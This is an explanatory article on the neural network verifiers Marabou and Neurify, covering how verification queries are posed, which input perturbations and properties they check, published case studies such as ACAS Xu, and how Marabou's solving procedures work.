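# Marabou and Neurify: What These Neural Network Verifiers Check, Which Distance Norms They Handle and How Large a Network They Can Verify

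## The question a neural network verifier answers

Marabou and Neurify are neural network verifiers. The user supplies a trained network, a range of inputs and a condition that the outputs should meet. The program then tries to prove that the outputs meet the condition for every input in the range, or to find an input for which they don't. Marabou is mostly the work of researchers at Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Neurify came from Columbia University.

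The condition is always narrower than "the network is right". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat correctly, and that people train networks for such jobs because they can't write the definition down. They can write down partial requirements, such as that altering a few pixels should not change a photograph's label, or that a factory robot should never exceed a certain speed. A verifier's proof covers only the requirement as written.

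### ReLU networks

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and adds a constant called a bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to this sum, a, and passes the result on. In the networks covered here, the function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, a), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with 0. If z is the list of numbers leaving one layer, W the table of weights into the next layer and b the list of biases, the next layer produces ReLU(Wz + b), with ReLU applied to each entry separately. The output layer usually computes weighted sums without applying a nonlinear function to them.

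Verification starts after training has set the network's weights and biases, so these are known constants and the network is a fixed function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers.

A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a score for each class and picks the class with the largest score. Many classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a verifier that checks only which class has the largest score can leave it out and compare the raw scores.

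A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand:

- a1 = x1 + x2
- a2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(a1) + ReLU(a2)

Both inputs range from −1 to 1. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.25, the sums are a1 = 0.25 and a2 = 0.75, so y = 1. With both signs reversed, both sums are negative and y = 0. Suppose someone needs a guarantee that y never exceeds 2.5. Both points meet this limit, but infinitely many others remain unchecked.

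### From a requirement to a query

The requirement is a statement about all allowed inputs. Verifiers turn it round and look for an exception. A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a forbidden output condition, which is the negation of the property that the user wants. The question is whether any allowed input produces the forbidden output. For the small network the query is to find x1 and x2 such that

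−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and y > 2.5.

The verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) if some input meets all the constraints and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does. These terms come from logic solvers and can be confusing at first, because SAT means that the property fails. The input that meets the constraints is a counterexample. UNSAT means that no counterexample exists, which proves the property.

*Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, a July 2026 tutorial by Isac, sets up Marabou's task this way, as an input condition joined to a negated output condition. The convention is general. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that specifications in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020, define counterexamples. The competition's file format, VNN-LIB, went for years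 without a formal account of what a query means. *VNN-LIB 2.0*, by Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), now defines a query as satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes every assertion in the file true together.

A query can take only a few lines of Python. An example in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) checks whether a network's first output can be at most half its second output when the first input is at least 0.1.

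Verifiers sometimes also run out of time or return "unknown". Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, got proofs, counterexamples and timeouts when they checked 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network scores five possible instructions to the aircraft, and the lowest score marks the best one. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver proved this property for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. A timeout leaves the property undecided and is not even weak evidence of a violation.

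Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score of the five in similar conditions. The solver found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction. So a counterexample shows that the network violates the written requirement, but a person still has to decide which of the two to change.

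### Local robustness as a list of comparisons

Local robustness is the property researchers have studied most, largely because it makes sense for almost any classifier. A network that puts an input x0 in class c is locally robust at x0, for a given distance ε, if it also puts every input within ε of x0 in class c. The norm determines how distance is measured. Under the most common choice, the L-infinity norm, each input number may change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

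Local robustness concerns only inputs near x0, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign guarantees nothing about the next photograph. A network can also be robust around x0 and still classify it incorrectly. Benchmarks usually avoid this by taking c to be the true label.

Write y_c for the score of class c and y_j for the score of some other class j. Then the property, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, set it out, is a list of linear comparisons:

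y_c − y_j > 0 for every class j other than c, at every allowed input.

A classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes, so there are nine comparisons. They all hold exactly when the smallest of the nine differences stays positive over the whole input set.

Negating the list turns its "and" into an "or", so a counterexample needs only one other class whose score is at least as high as that of class c. The verifier can therefore run nine separate queries, each with a single forbidden condition y_j ≥ y_c. Robustness holds if all nine queries return UNSAT and fails if any returns SAT. For networks like those of ACAS Xu, where the lowest score wins, the inequalities are reversed.

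Each difference y_c − y_j is a weighted sum of outputs, so one can add it to the network as an extra final layer. The query then concerns a single number and a threshold, as it already does for the two-input network. Liu and colleagues describe a version of this method that combines several linear output conditions into one number by adding a maximum operation. This is why much of the literature discusses only the smallest or largest value of one output.

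### Why running the network is not enough

Testing many inputs, the obvious alternative to verification, can miss violations. If the two-input network had to meet the stricter requirement that y never exceeds 1.99, it would fail at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y is 2. But the inputs that violate this requirement fill only about 0.25% of the input square, so a hundred random tests would miss all of them more than 75% of the time. An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the violating region can be a far smaller share of the input space.

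Running more tests makes finding a fault more likely but cannot prove that none exists. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work for ACAS Xu ran 1.5 million simulated encounters. They judge this insufficient to prove that the networks have no faulty behaviour, since the inputs vary continuously and the tests cover only finitely many points.

Adversarial attacks are a more directed way to search. A typical attack starts at an allowed input and repeatedly makes the small change expected to most reduce the margin between the right class and a rival, while staying inside the allowed set. If it finds a misclassified input, the property is false. Verifiers often run an attack first because it takes little compute. But the attack follows the local slope of the function and can get stuck, so failing to find a misclassified input doesn't prove that the property is true.

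Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoundnessBench* that a network can withstand strong attacks and still not be robust. They trained 26 networks containing 206 planted counterexamples. The training had two conflicting aims, to misclassify the planted points by a slim margin and to withstand attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could still find, leaving only certain violations that strong attacks miss. Because the data were synthetic and the networks were designed to hide their counterexamples, the benchmark doesn't measure how often a failed attack is misleading for an ordinary network.

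### Phases and linear cases

Proof is possible because a ReLU is made up of two straight pieces. The ReLU is active and outputs its sum a when a is at least 0, and it is inactive and outputs 0 when a is at most 0. (When a is exactly 0, both pieces give 0.) The piece that a ReLU is on is called its phase.

Once every phase is fixed, the network is a linear function. For one hidden layer with weights W1 and biases b1, and output weights W2 and biases b2, let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The output is then

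W2 D (W1 x + b1) + b2,

and this contains nothing except multiplication by constants and addition. Deeper networks work the same way, with one such matrix per hidden layer. The assumption about each phase is also linear, since it just restricts a weighted sum to be at least 0 or at most 0. So within one combination of phases, finding the largest possible output means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. That is a linear program, and standard software solves linear programs quickly.

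The two-input network has four combinations:

| a1 = x1 + x2 | a2 = x1 − x2 | Inputs in this case | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2 | y = 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| active | inactive | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ −x1 | y = x1 + x2 | 2, at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
| inactive | active | −x2 ≥ x1 and −x2 ≥ −x1 | y = x1 − x2 | 2, at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 |
| inactive | inactive | −x1 ≥ x2 and −x1 ≥ −x2 | y = 0 | 0 |

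The four cases cover the whole input square, so the true maximum of y is 2. The requirement y ≤ 2.5 holds with 0.5 to spare, and the correct answer to the query is UNSAT. The four small calculations in the table are a complete proof, even though the square contains infinitely many inputs.

Each ReLU that could be in either phase doubles the number of combinations, so n of them leave up to 2^n linear cases to check. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every query is unlikely to exist.

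But n in this formula is often much smaller than the number of ReLUs in the network, because it counts only the unstable ones. A ReLU is unstable if the limits computed so far on its sum a allow both phases somewhere in the input set. In the example, a1 and a2 both range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable. If the inputs are restricted to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums stay between 0.1 and 1.4, so both ReLUs are always active and a single row of the table covers every input. Whether a ReLU is unstable therefore depends on the query as well as on the network. It also depends on how tight the limits are, because loose limits can make a ReLU count as unstable even though it never changes phase.

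Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), who introduced Neurify in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, call unstable ReLUs "overestimated nodes". They observe that in most networks only a small proportion of the ReLUs are unstable for a given range of inputs. Much of the skill in verification is in keeping that number small and avoiding most of the combinations these ReLUs would otherwise produce.

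### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it would give a definite answer to every query it supports. In practice, a complete verifier can still time out.

Soundness is easy to achieve without completeness. In the two-input network, neither a1 nor a2 can exceed 2, so neither ReLU can output more than 2, and y is at most 4. This reasoning is sound and proves the requirement y ≤ 5, but it can't settle whether y ≤ 2.5, because it ignores the fact that a1 and a2 can't both equal 2 at the same input. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes incomplete verifiers as methods that compute a cautious limit on the output, which either proves the property or leaves the question open. Complete verifiers commonly use such quick estimates and divide the problem into cases wherever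 the estimate is too crude.

The two definite answers also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the proposed counterexample. Neurify does this itself, because its approximations can produce spurious counterexamples, which violate the property in the simplified problem but not in the real network. An UNSAT answer comes with no input to test. The VNN-COMP rules reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues explain, the tool that reports a violation must prove it, since only that tool can settle the dispute by producing an input. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout carries no penalty.

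Strictly speaking, soundness belongs to a method, and a program that implements a sound method may still contain bugs.

### Where the two tools came from

Marabou descends from Reluplex, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which is a type of program that combines logical case analysis with a procedure for arithmetic. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. Marabou appeared in 2019 as an implementation of the Reluplex procedure written from scratch. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou 2.0 supported more than ten types of nonlinear function, up from two in the original version.

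Neurify's predecessor is ReluVal, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) presented in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. They considered the overhead of SMT solvers the main obstacle and instead used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers rather than single numbers. The same five authors followed it with Neurify later that year.

The two families have since mixed somewhat. Marabou 2.0 includes symbolic bound propagation, a technique from ReluVal, among its methods for bounding the values of units. Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana, who both worked on Neurify, later co-wrote the 2021 paper on β-CROWN. That method is now part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026, where neither Marabou nor Neurify competed.

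## What Marabou and Neurify have been used to check

Published queries for Marabou and Neurify differ mainly in the inputs they allow and the outputs they forbid. The simplest queries fix a region of inputs in advance, without starting from a particular image or recording.

### Regions of airspace

The best-known queries of this kind concern the ACAS Xu networks. Engineers first built this collision avoidance system around a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As Katz and colleagues explain, an array of 45 networks can replace the table and takes up less than 3 megabytes. The previous advice (five options) and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds) determine which network runs. That network then receives five numbers:

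- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, in feet
- θ, the direction in which the other aircraft lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the other aircraft's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

Six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each convert these numbers into five scores, one for each instruction: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

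Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Under the third, a network must not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it. The allowed inputs are

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960.

The limits on θ allow about 3.4 degrees on either side of straight ahead. The network's advice is the option with the lowest score, so the forbidden output condition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four. All four comparisons must hold at once, so one query per network is enough. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies. The other three networks are for cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

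The regions vary a lot in size. The seventh property forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large and covers every distance, direction, heading and speed the network accepts. Reluplex timed out on it. The eighth, also for large vertical separation, requires a network that last advised "weak left" to repeat this or switch to "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already pointed to this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues report that retraining would address it. Wang and colleagues later ran Neurify on the same ten properties and five more.

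### A steering angle and a changing image

Most other properties start from a real input and vary it. Wang and colleagues did this with DAVE, a self-driving network that reads a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers, and outputs a steering angle. Because the output is an angle rather than a class, they required the angle y for every allowed version of the image to stay less than 30 degrees from the original angle, y0. The property is violated if y ≥ y0 + 30 or y ≤ y0 − 30.

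The reference angle y0 is the network's own output for the original image, so DAVE passes the check even if it steers towards a ditch on that image, as long as it keeps doing so on all the altered ones.

Two of the image changes were brightness and contrast. A brightness change must mean that all pixels change by the same amount, although Wang and colleagues write the condition as X − ε ≤ X′ ≤ X + ε, where X is the original image and X′ the altered one. Read pixel by pixel, that formula is the same as the L-infinity condition, which lets every pixel change independently. The two tests gave opposite results, however. With ε = 10, DAVE was safe on all ten images in the brightness test and had violations on all ten in the L-infinity test. Changing all pixels by the same amount also fits how Neurify checks brightness, since it cuts all the input ranges in half simultaneously.

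An L-infinity proof for changes of up to ε also covers every brightness shift of up to ε, but a brightness proof doesn't cover speckled noise. A brightness shift changes all 30,000 values in this image by the same amount, whereas an L-infinity change can alter each value independently.

The two-input network from the previous section shows the same gap on a small scale. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.25, y = 1, and each input can change by up to 0.25. A brightness change shifts both inputs by the same amount, so x1 − x2 stays at 0.75 and y never falls below 0.75. If the inputs change independently, they can reach x1 = 0.25 and x2 = 0, where y is 0.5. The requirement y ≥ 0.6 therefore holds for brightness changes but not for independent ones.

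Marabou users can express brightness changes by adding a layer in front of the network. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, did this for an Airbus prototype with roughly 8,000 ReLUs that sorts 32 by 32 pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and images with no object. The added layer takes one extra input, b, and adds it to every pixel. Limiting b to between −β and β allows exactly the brightness shifts of size β or less. If the original pixels may also vary by up to ε each, the same query covers both noise and brightness.

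Contrast is less standardised. For Wang and colleagues it means multiplying the image by a factor between 1 and ε, which also makes the whole image darker or lighter. Elboher and colleagues instead stretch or compress each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level μ:

x′ = μ + c(x − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

The two definitions agree only when μ is 0, so "robust to contrast" can mean different things in different tools' results. Because c multiplies the pixel values in the second definition, Elboher and colleagues treat the image as a constant and build a separate network for each image. They saw no immediate way to combine contrast with noise.

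They found the classifier considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. Noise of size ε includes every brightness shift of size ε, so by definition it can't be easier to withstand. They also avoided nearly 60% of their queries, because a counterexample for a small change remains one when larger changes are allowed, and a proof for large changes covers all smaller ones.

### Permissions added to malware

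Drebin is a dataset of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, that describes each app by yes-or-no features. Wang and colleagues trained three networks on it, each with 545,334 inputs, to tell malicious apps from benign ones. They checked whether someone could disguise malware by adding permissions to it without changing what it does. Any permission the app lacks may change from 0 to 1, while every other feature stays fixed. The property is violated if the network classifies the altered app as benign.

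Unlike a ball around the original app, this input set allows changes in only one direction. That fits the threat, because an app still works if it requests an extra permission but may break if it loses one. However, Neurify works with ranges, and a range from 0 to 1 includes fractions that no app can have. A proof over the range still covers every real app in it, but a counterexample with half a permission wouldn't correspond to any app. The property also doesn't cover other disguises, such as rewriting the code.

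### Several copies of a network, and its hidden units

Some requirements compare several runs of a network, such as the global version of robustness that Katz and colleagues define. They place two copies of the network side by side, constrain their inputs to lie within δ of each other, and require each pair of matching outputs to differ by at most ε. A proof would cover every input the network accepts, far more than a proof of local robustness covers. They managed such proofs only for small networks, because the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs and the inputs no longer lie in a small region.

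Marabou's interface lets users build queries by hand. Wu and colleagues describe one for Decima, a scheduler that decides which computing jobs run next on a shared cluster. The query checks strategy-proofness, meaning that no user can get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. The query compares how Decima treats an honest request with how it treats dishonest ones. Marabou proved the property for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations for some.

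Decima is a graph neural network, which is hard to write in ONNX, the usual file format for networks, so the researchers entered its constraints through Marabou's Python interface. A scheduler makes many decisions in a row, and a false request could bring an advantage only after several of them, so *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) treats single-step and multi-step strategy-proofness separately. Its tool, vegas, checks the multi-step version by enumerating possible sequences of decisions and repeatedly running the single-step check.

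Robot navigation also calls for several copies. Wu and colleagues report that Amir and colleagues used Marabou to look for infinite loops in the behaviour of a real navigation robot. If s_t is the robot's situation at step t, N is the network that picks its action, and T gives the situation that follows, the query is to find values with

s_(t+1) = T(s_t, N(s_t)) at each step, and s_k = s_1.

Each step uses its own copy of N, and constraints express T. A SAT answer gives a route that returns the robot to its starting point, after which it repeats the same moves forever. Marabou found loops for some trained robots where gradient-based attacks found none, and researchers later saw such loops on the physical robot. An UNSAT answer rules out only loops of the chosen length, and checking for longer loops requires more copies of N.

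Marabou can also constrain a network's hidden neurons. A neuron activation pattern lists hidden ReLUs and the phase, active or inactive, that each must be in. To require that a ReLU is active, the user sets the lower bound of its input to 0. The set of network inputs that produce a pattern can be much larger and more irregular than a ball around one image. Gopinath and colleagues observed that certain patterns in a given network seem always to occur with the same prediction. According to Wu and colleagues, Geng and colleagues then used Marabou to prove such a link.

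To explain a single decision, the user fixes some features of the input, lets the others vary and checks whether the decision can change. If it can't, the fixed features are enough to produce the decision.

### A satellite and a wildfire detector

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) applies Marabou to software that looks for early signs of failure in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn it. Python code first converts measurements of spin and friction into two histograms. Two networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs, then look for two types of fault and rate their urgency from 1 to 3.

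The team wanted to know how much sensor noise, drift or missing data the software can tolerate. Marabou can't analyse the Python code, so they distorted each recording ten times, ran the code on the results and noted the lowest and highest value of each histogram bar. Marabou then checked every histogram between these limits. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that the limits can miss histograms that real noise would produce and include others that it never would. The proofs are therefore exact for the networks but only suggest how the software would handle real noise. Going from ten distortions to a hundred widened the limits by only about 2%, which is somewhat reassuring.

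They also looked for conditions that guarantee one network's answer for every recording that meets them. The network always reports the lowest urgency level of one fault if each histogram bar stays within set limits and the sum of the bars, weighted by position, is between 1.32 and 1.83. In their data, 11% of the histograms of that class did not meet these conditions. They found no suitable conditions for the middle urgency level, or for any level of the other fault.

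The wildfire detector comes from veriFIRE, a project of the Hebrew University and the defence company Elbit Systems. Isac includes it in his Marabou tutorial, but the 2026 experiments ran on α,β-CROWN. They still belong here, because the queries use the same kind of added layer as the Airbus ones and would suit any verifier that supports the network. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, planted a simulated fire signal t in a real infrared background b and multiplied the signal by a strength s. With f for the detector's confidence, the property is

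f(b + s·t) ≥ f(b + t) for every s from 1 to 2.

So as a fire gets stronger, the network's confidence that it is a fire must never drop below its starting value. This property held for 1,134 of 2,011 backgrounds and failed for the other 877. It allows confidence to rise and then fall, as long as it doesn't drop below that starting value. The original, stronger requirement compared every pair of strengths and would forbid any such fall.

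The second property Refaeli and colleagues tested was that the detector must raise the alarm however the sensor blurs a fire. Four numbers describe the blur and the fire: two for the fire's position within a pixel, one for the spread of the blur and one for the intensity. The manufacturer's blur formula is too complicated for the verifier, so they trained a small network to imitate it and connected that network to the detector. Most of the queries for this property timed out.

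### What each tool can express

| | Neurify | Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | a range for each input, plus an optional L1 or L2 limit on the total change | ranges, plus any linear constraints |
| Outputs | comparisons between outputs or with a fixed number | any linear constraints, including ones that link outputs to inputs |
| Hidden units | no constraints in the published properties | any linear constraints |
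| Networks per query | one | several, including copies of one network |
| Functions | ReLU | more than ten non-linear types, including ReLU, maximum, sigmoid and rounding |

The two-input network shows what Marabou's extra freedom allows. Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 2·x2 whenever the first ReLU is active and the second inactive. The query is

a1 ≥ 0, a2 ≤ 0 and y > 2·x2,

which links two hidden sums, an output and an input. The answer is UNSAT: under these phases y equals x1 + x2, and a2 ≤ 0 means that x1 is at most x2. Neurify's input ranges and output comparisons can't state this directly. The satellite team's limit on a weighted sum of histogram bars is a practical case of the same thing, since it ties many inputs together.

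Adding layers to the network narrows the difference between Marabou and Neurify. Brightness needs a constraint that ties all the pixels together, but if an added layer computes the pixels from b, the query only has to give a range for that one input. Any verifier that accepts the enlarged network can then handle it. Neurify is also less convenient in practice, because its developers wrote the properties for benchmarks such as DAVE into the program's code instead of having the program read them from a separate file.

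Marabou can't necessarily settle every property that a user can state. Its main search is complete for functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU and maximum, but curved functions such as the sigmoid need approximations.

### The gap between specification and intent

A formal property can be narrower than what its author intended, as with the head-on property for ACAS Xu. The heading ψ runs from −π to π, and both ends of this range mean that the other aircraft is flying in exactly the opposite direction. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 covers aircraft whose course is slightly to one side of that direction. For those slightly to the other side, ψ is close to −π, so the 42 proofs leave them out, although the property's description in words includes them.

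None of the ten properties rules out a collision either, because whether the aircraft collide depends on how they move after each instruction. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that analysed this motion for the lookup-table version.

The objection is more serious for image networks, because local robustness doesn't establish how the network treats other images or whether its original label was right. A proof that tiny changes to one sunny photograph don't alter its label is little help in determining whether a car will recognise pedestrians in fog.

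One reply is to describe the inputs with a second network. Wu and colleagues give the example of a generative model trained to produce images that imitate a change in the weather. The user connects its output to the classifier and uses Marabou to check whether any setting of the generator changes the classifier's prediction. This is much closer to what people care about, but the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include, for example, all real fog. The wildfire project has a milder version of this problem. Its blur network's errors stayed below the sensor's noise on its training and test data, but Refaeli and colleagues leave a formal check of that network to future work.

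The other reply is to verify the whole system around the network. Wu and colleagues point to an "embedding gap" between the requirements engineers write, which are in terms of the problem, such as distances and speeds, and the lists of rescaled numbers a verifier works on. General theorem provers can reason about the system but not about a large network, and network verifiers have the opposite limitation. A language called Vehicle is designed to connect the two, with Marabou as its default verifier. Verifying the whole system also requires a mathematical description of every other part. In the satellite software, that would include the Python code that turns sensor readings into histograms.

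## How Marabou decides a query

Marabou treats a query as a system of constraints. Some come from the network's weighted sums and ReLUs, and the others come from the allowed inputs and the forbidden output.

Only the ReLUs make this system hard to solve, because linear programming handles the other constraints quickly. In the basic loop described in Isac's tutorial, the solver first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If there are none, it returns UNSAT. If it finds some, it checks whether they also satisfy the ReLUs, and returns SAT if they do. If they don't, it splits the query in two and repeats the loop on each part.

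This division between case analysis and arithmetic comes from SMT solvers, where it is called DPLL(T). Marabou uses a "lazy" version, which delays each split because many ReLUs may never need one.

### Equations, bounds and ReLU constraints

Every number in the network becomes a variable, and each ReLU gets two, one for its sum a and one for its output z. Marabou then looks for a list of values V such that

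A·V = 0, l ≤ V ≤ u, and z = ReLU(a) for every ReLU.

The table A holds the coefficients of the equations, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds of the variables.

In the two-input network, the user wants a guarantee that y never exceeds 2.5. Linear solvers work with "at least" and "at most" rather than strict inequalities, so the query asks for y ≥ 2.5. If that is impossible, so is y > 2.5. The network gives three equations:

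- x1 + x2 − a1 = 0
- x1 − x2 − a2 = 0
- z1 + z2 − y = 0

Marabou's preprocessor adds a nonnegative variable, s = z − a, for each ReLU. An active ReLU has s = 0 and an inactive one has z = 0. Marabou can therefore fix a ReLU's phase by lowering one upper bound to 0, without changing the equations. Wu and colleagues report that this cut the running time of the linear solver in Marabou 2.0 by more than half. It also saves memory, because Marabou no longer stores a full copy of the equations at every split.

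| Variables | Meaning | Starting bounds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | inputs | −1 to 1 |
| a1, a2 | weighted sums | −2 to 2 |
| z1, z2 | ReLU outputs | 0 to 2 |
| s1, s2 | output minus sum | 0 to 4 |
| y | network output | 2.5 to 4 |

### Preprocessing and bound propagation

Next, the preprocessor repeatedly tightens the bounds using every constraint, including the one on the output, which is enough to settle the example. Since z2 is at most 2 and y is at least 2.5, z1 must be at least 0.5, so the first ReLU is active, and so is the second, by the same reasoning. Both sums are then at least 0.5, which confines x2 to between −0.5 and 0.5 and caps both sums at 1.5. Another round raises z1 and z2 to at least 1, forces x2 to be 0 and caps both sums at 1. Now y can't exceed 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the answer is UNSAT.

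Most queries on larger networks also need a search. To show how the search works, the rest of the example uses only bounds computed forwards from the inputs and leaves out what y ≥ 2.5 implies about the hidden units.

The preprocessor also removes ReLUs whose phase it has fixed, merges variables that are always equal and drops constants. It records these changes so that it can translate a counterexample back into the original variables. The first version of Marabou also had the bound-tightening pass, but it could delay the whole run. A better data structure made the pass about 60 times faster in version 2.0.

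A separate component, the network-level reasoner, works with whole layers. The user doesn't have to describe the layers, because the reasoner tries to reconstruct them from the constraints. It has seven ways of computing bounds. The default, DeepPoly/CROWN, bounds each unit by linear functions of earlier units instead of by plain numbers. In the example this gives y ≤ 3, whereas simple intervals give y ≤ 4, and neither bound rules out 2.5. Marabou reruns this analysis with the latest bounds each time the search reaches a new state.

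### The linear search

For linear programming, each unstable ReLU needs a linear stand-in. Marabou uses a triangle known as the Planet relaxation. If a can range from l (negative) to u (positive), the output z must satisfy

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

The two lower edges of the triangle are the true ReLU. The relaxation also allows the triangle's other points, which the ReLU cannot produce. In the example, the third constraint is z ≤ a/2 + 1 for both ReLUs.

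Marabou solves the linear constraints with its own implementation of the simplex method. Simplex gives every variable a value so that all the equations hold, though some values may start outside their bounds. The equations express some of the variables, called basic, in terms of the rest. If a basic variable is out of bounds, simplex swaps its role with that of a non-basic variable that can still move in the direction needed, a step called a pivot, and then moves the first variable back within its bounds. This may push another variable out of bounds, so the process repeats until every variable is within bounds, or until one is out and none of the variables it depends on can move in the direction needed to bring it back. In the second case, the constraints contradict each other.

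For y ≥ 2.5, simplex can find x1 = 1, x2 = 0, a1 = a2 = 1, z1 = z2 = 1.25 and y = 2.5. These values satisfy every linear constraint, but a ReLU with a sum of 1 outputs 1, not 1.25, so they are not a counterexample.

### Reluplex repaired one ReLU at a time

Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, treated a violated ReLU much as simplex treats a variable that is out of bounds. It changed either a or z so that the pair satisfied the ReLU, then used simplex to fix any bounds this change had violated.

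Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x and two hidden sums, x and −x. The output is the total of the two ReLU outputs. They ask for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with everything at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, so the first ReLU's output also has to rise to 0.5. That ReLU's sum is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 to match. The equations then require x = 0.5 and a second sum of −0.5. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex returns SAT without splitting on either ReLU.

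Repairs can also repeat in a cycle. In the two-input example, lowering z1 from 1.25 to its correct value of 1 makes y too small, and simplex may then raise z2 to 1.5. Correcting z2 may in turn push z1 up to 1.5, and so on. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* that only a split can end such a cycle. Reluplex split on a ReLU after five attempts to repair it, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment.

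Even so, waiting before splitting worked far better than the alternatives of the time. On eight simple satisfiable queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and none of the four general SMT solvers solved more than two. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often fixed the phases of all the others. For the head-on property from the previous section, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits across 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network, far below the theoretical 2^300 cases.

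### DeepSoI minimises the total violation

Marabou 2.0 uses a different procedure by default, called DeepSoI. The name refers to the "sum of infeasibilities", a measure from convex optimisation of how far a set of values is from satisfying its constraints. DeepSoI measures the violation of a ReLU as

min(z − a, z).

The first term is the distance from the active piece of the ReLU, and the second is the distance from the inactive piece. Neither can be negative inside the triangle, and the smaller of them is 0 exactly when the ReLU is satisfied. The values that simplex found above have a violation of 0.25 at each ReLU, or 0.5 in total. If Marabou can reduce the total to 0, it has found a real counterexample.

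Linear programming can't minimise this total directly, because of the "min". It can do so once each ReLU has been assigned one of its two terms, since the total is then linear. Wu and colleagues call such an assignment a phase pattern. The example has four:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Total violation | Lowest value when y ≥ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | y − 2·x1 | 0.5 |
| active | inactive | y − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
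| inactive | active | y − x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
| inactive | inactive | y | 2.5 |

The total never falls below 0.5. So the relaxed constraints have solutions, but none of them is something the network can actually do.

With n unstable ReLUs there are 2^n patterns, too many to try them all, so DeepSoI samples them. It picks a ReLU at random, switches its term and solves the new linear program, starting from the previous solution. It always accepts a pattern with a lower or equal minimum. If the minimum rises by Δ, it accepts the pattern with probability exp(−βΔ), so the search can continue even when every switch would raise the minimum. The 2022 experiments used β = 10. At that setting, DeepSoI would accept a move from a minimum of 0.5 to one of 2.5 in the example with a probability of about two in a billion.

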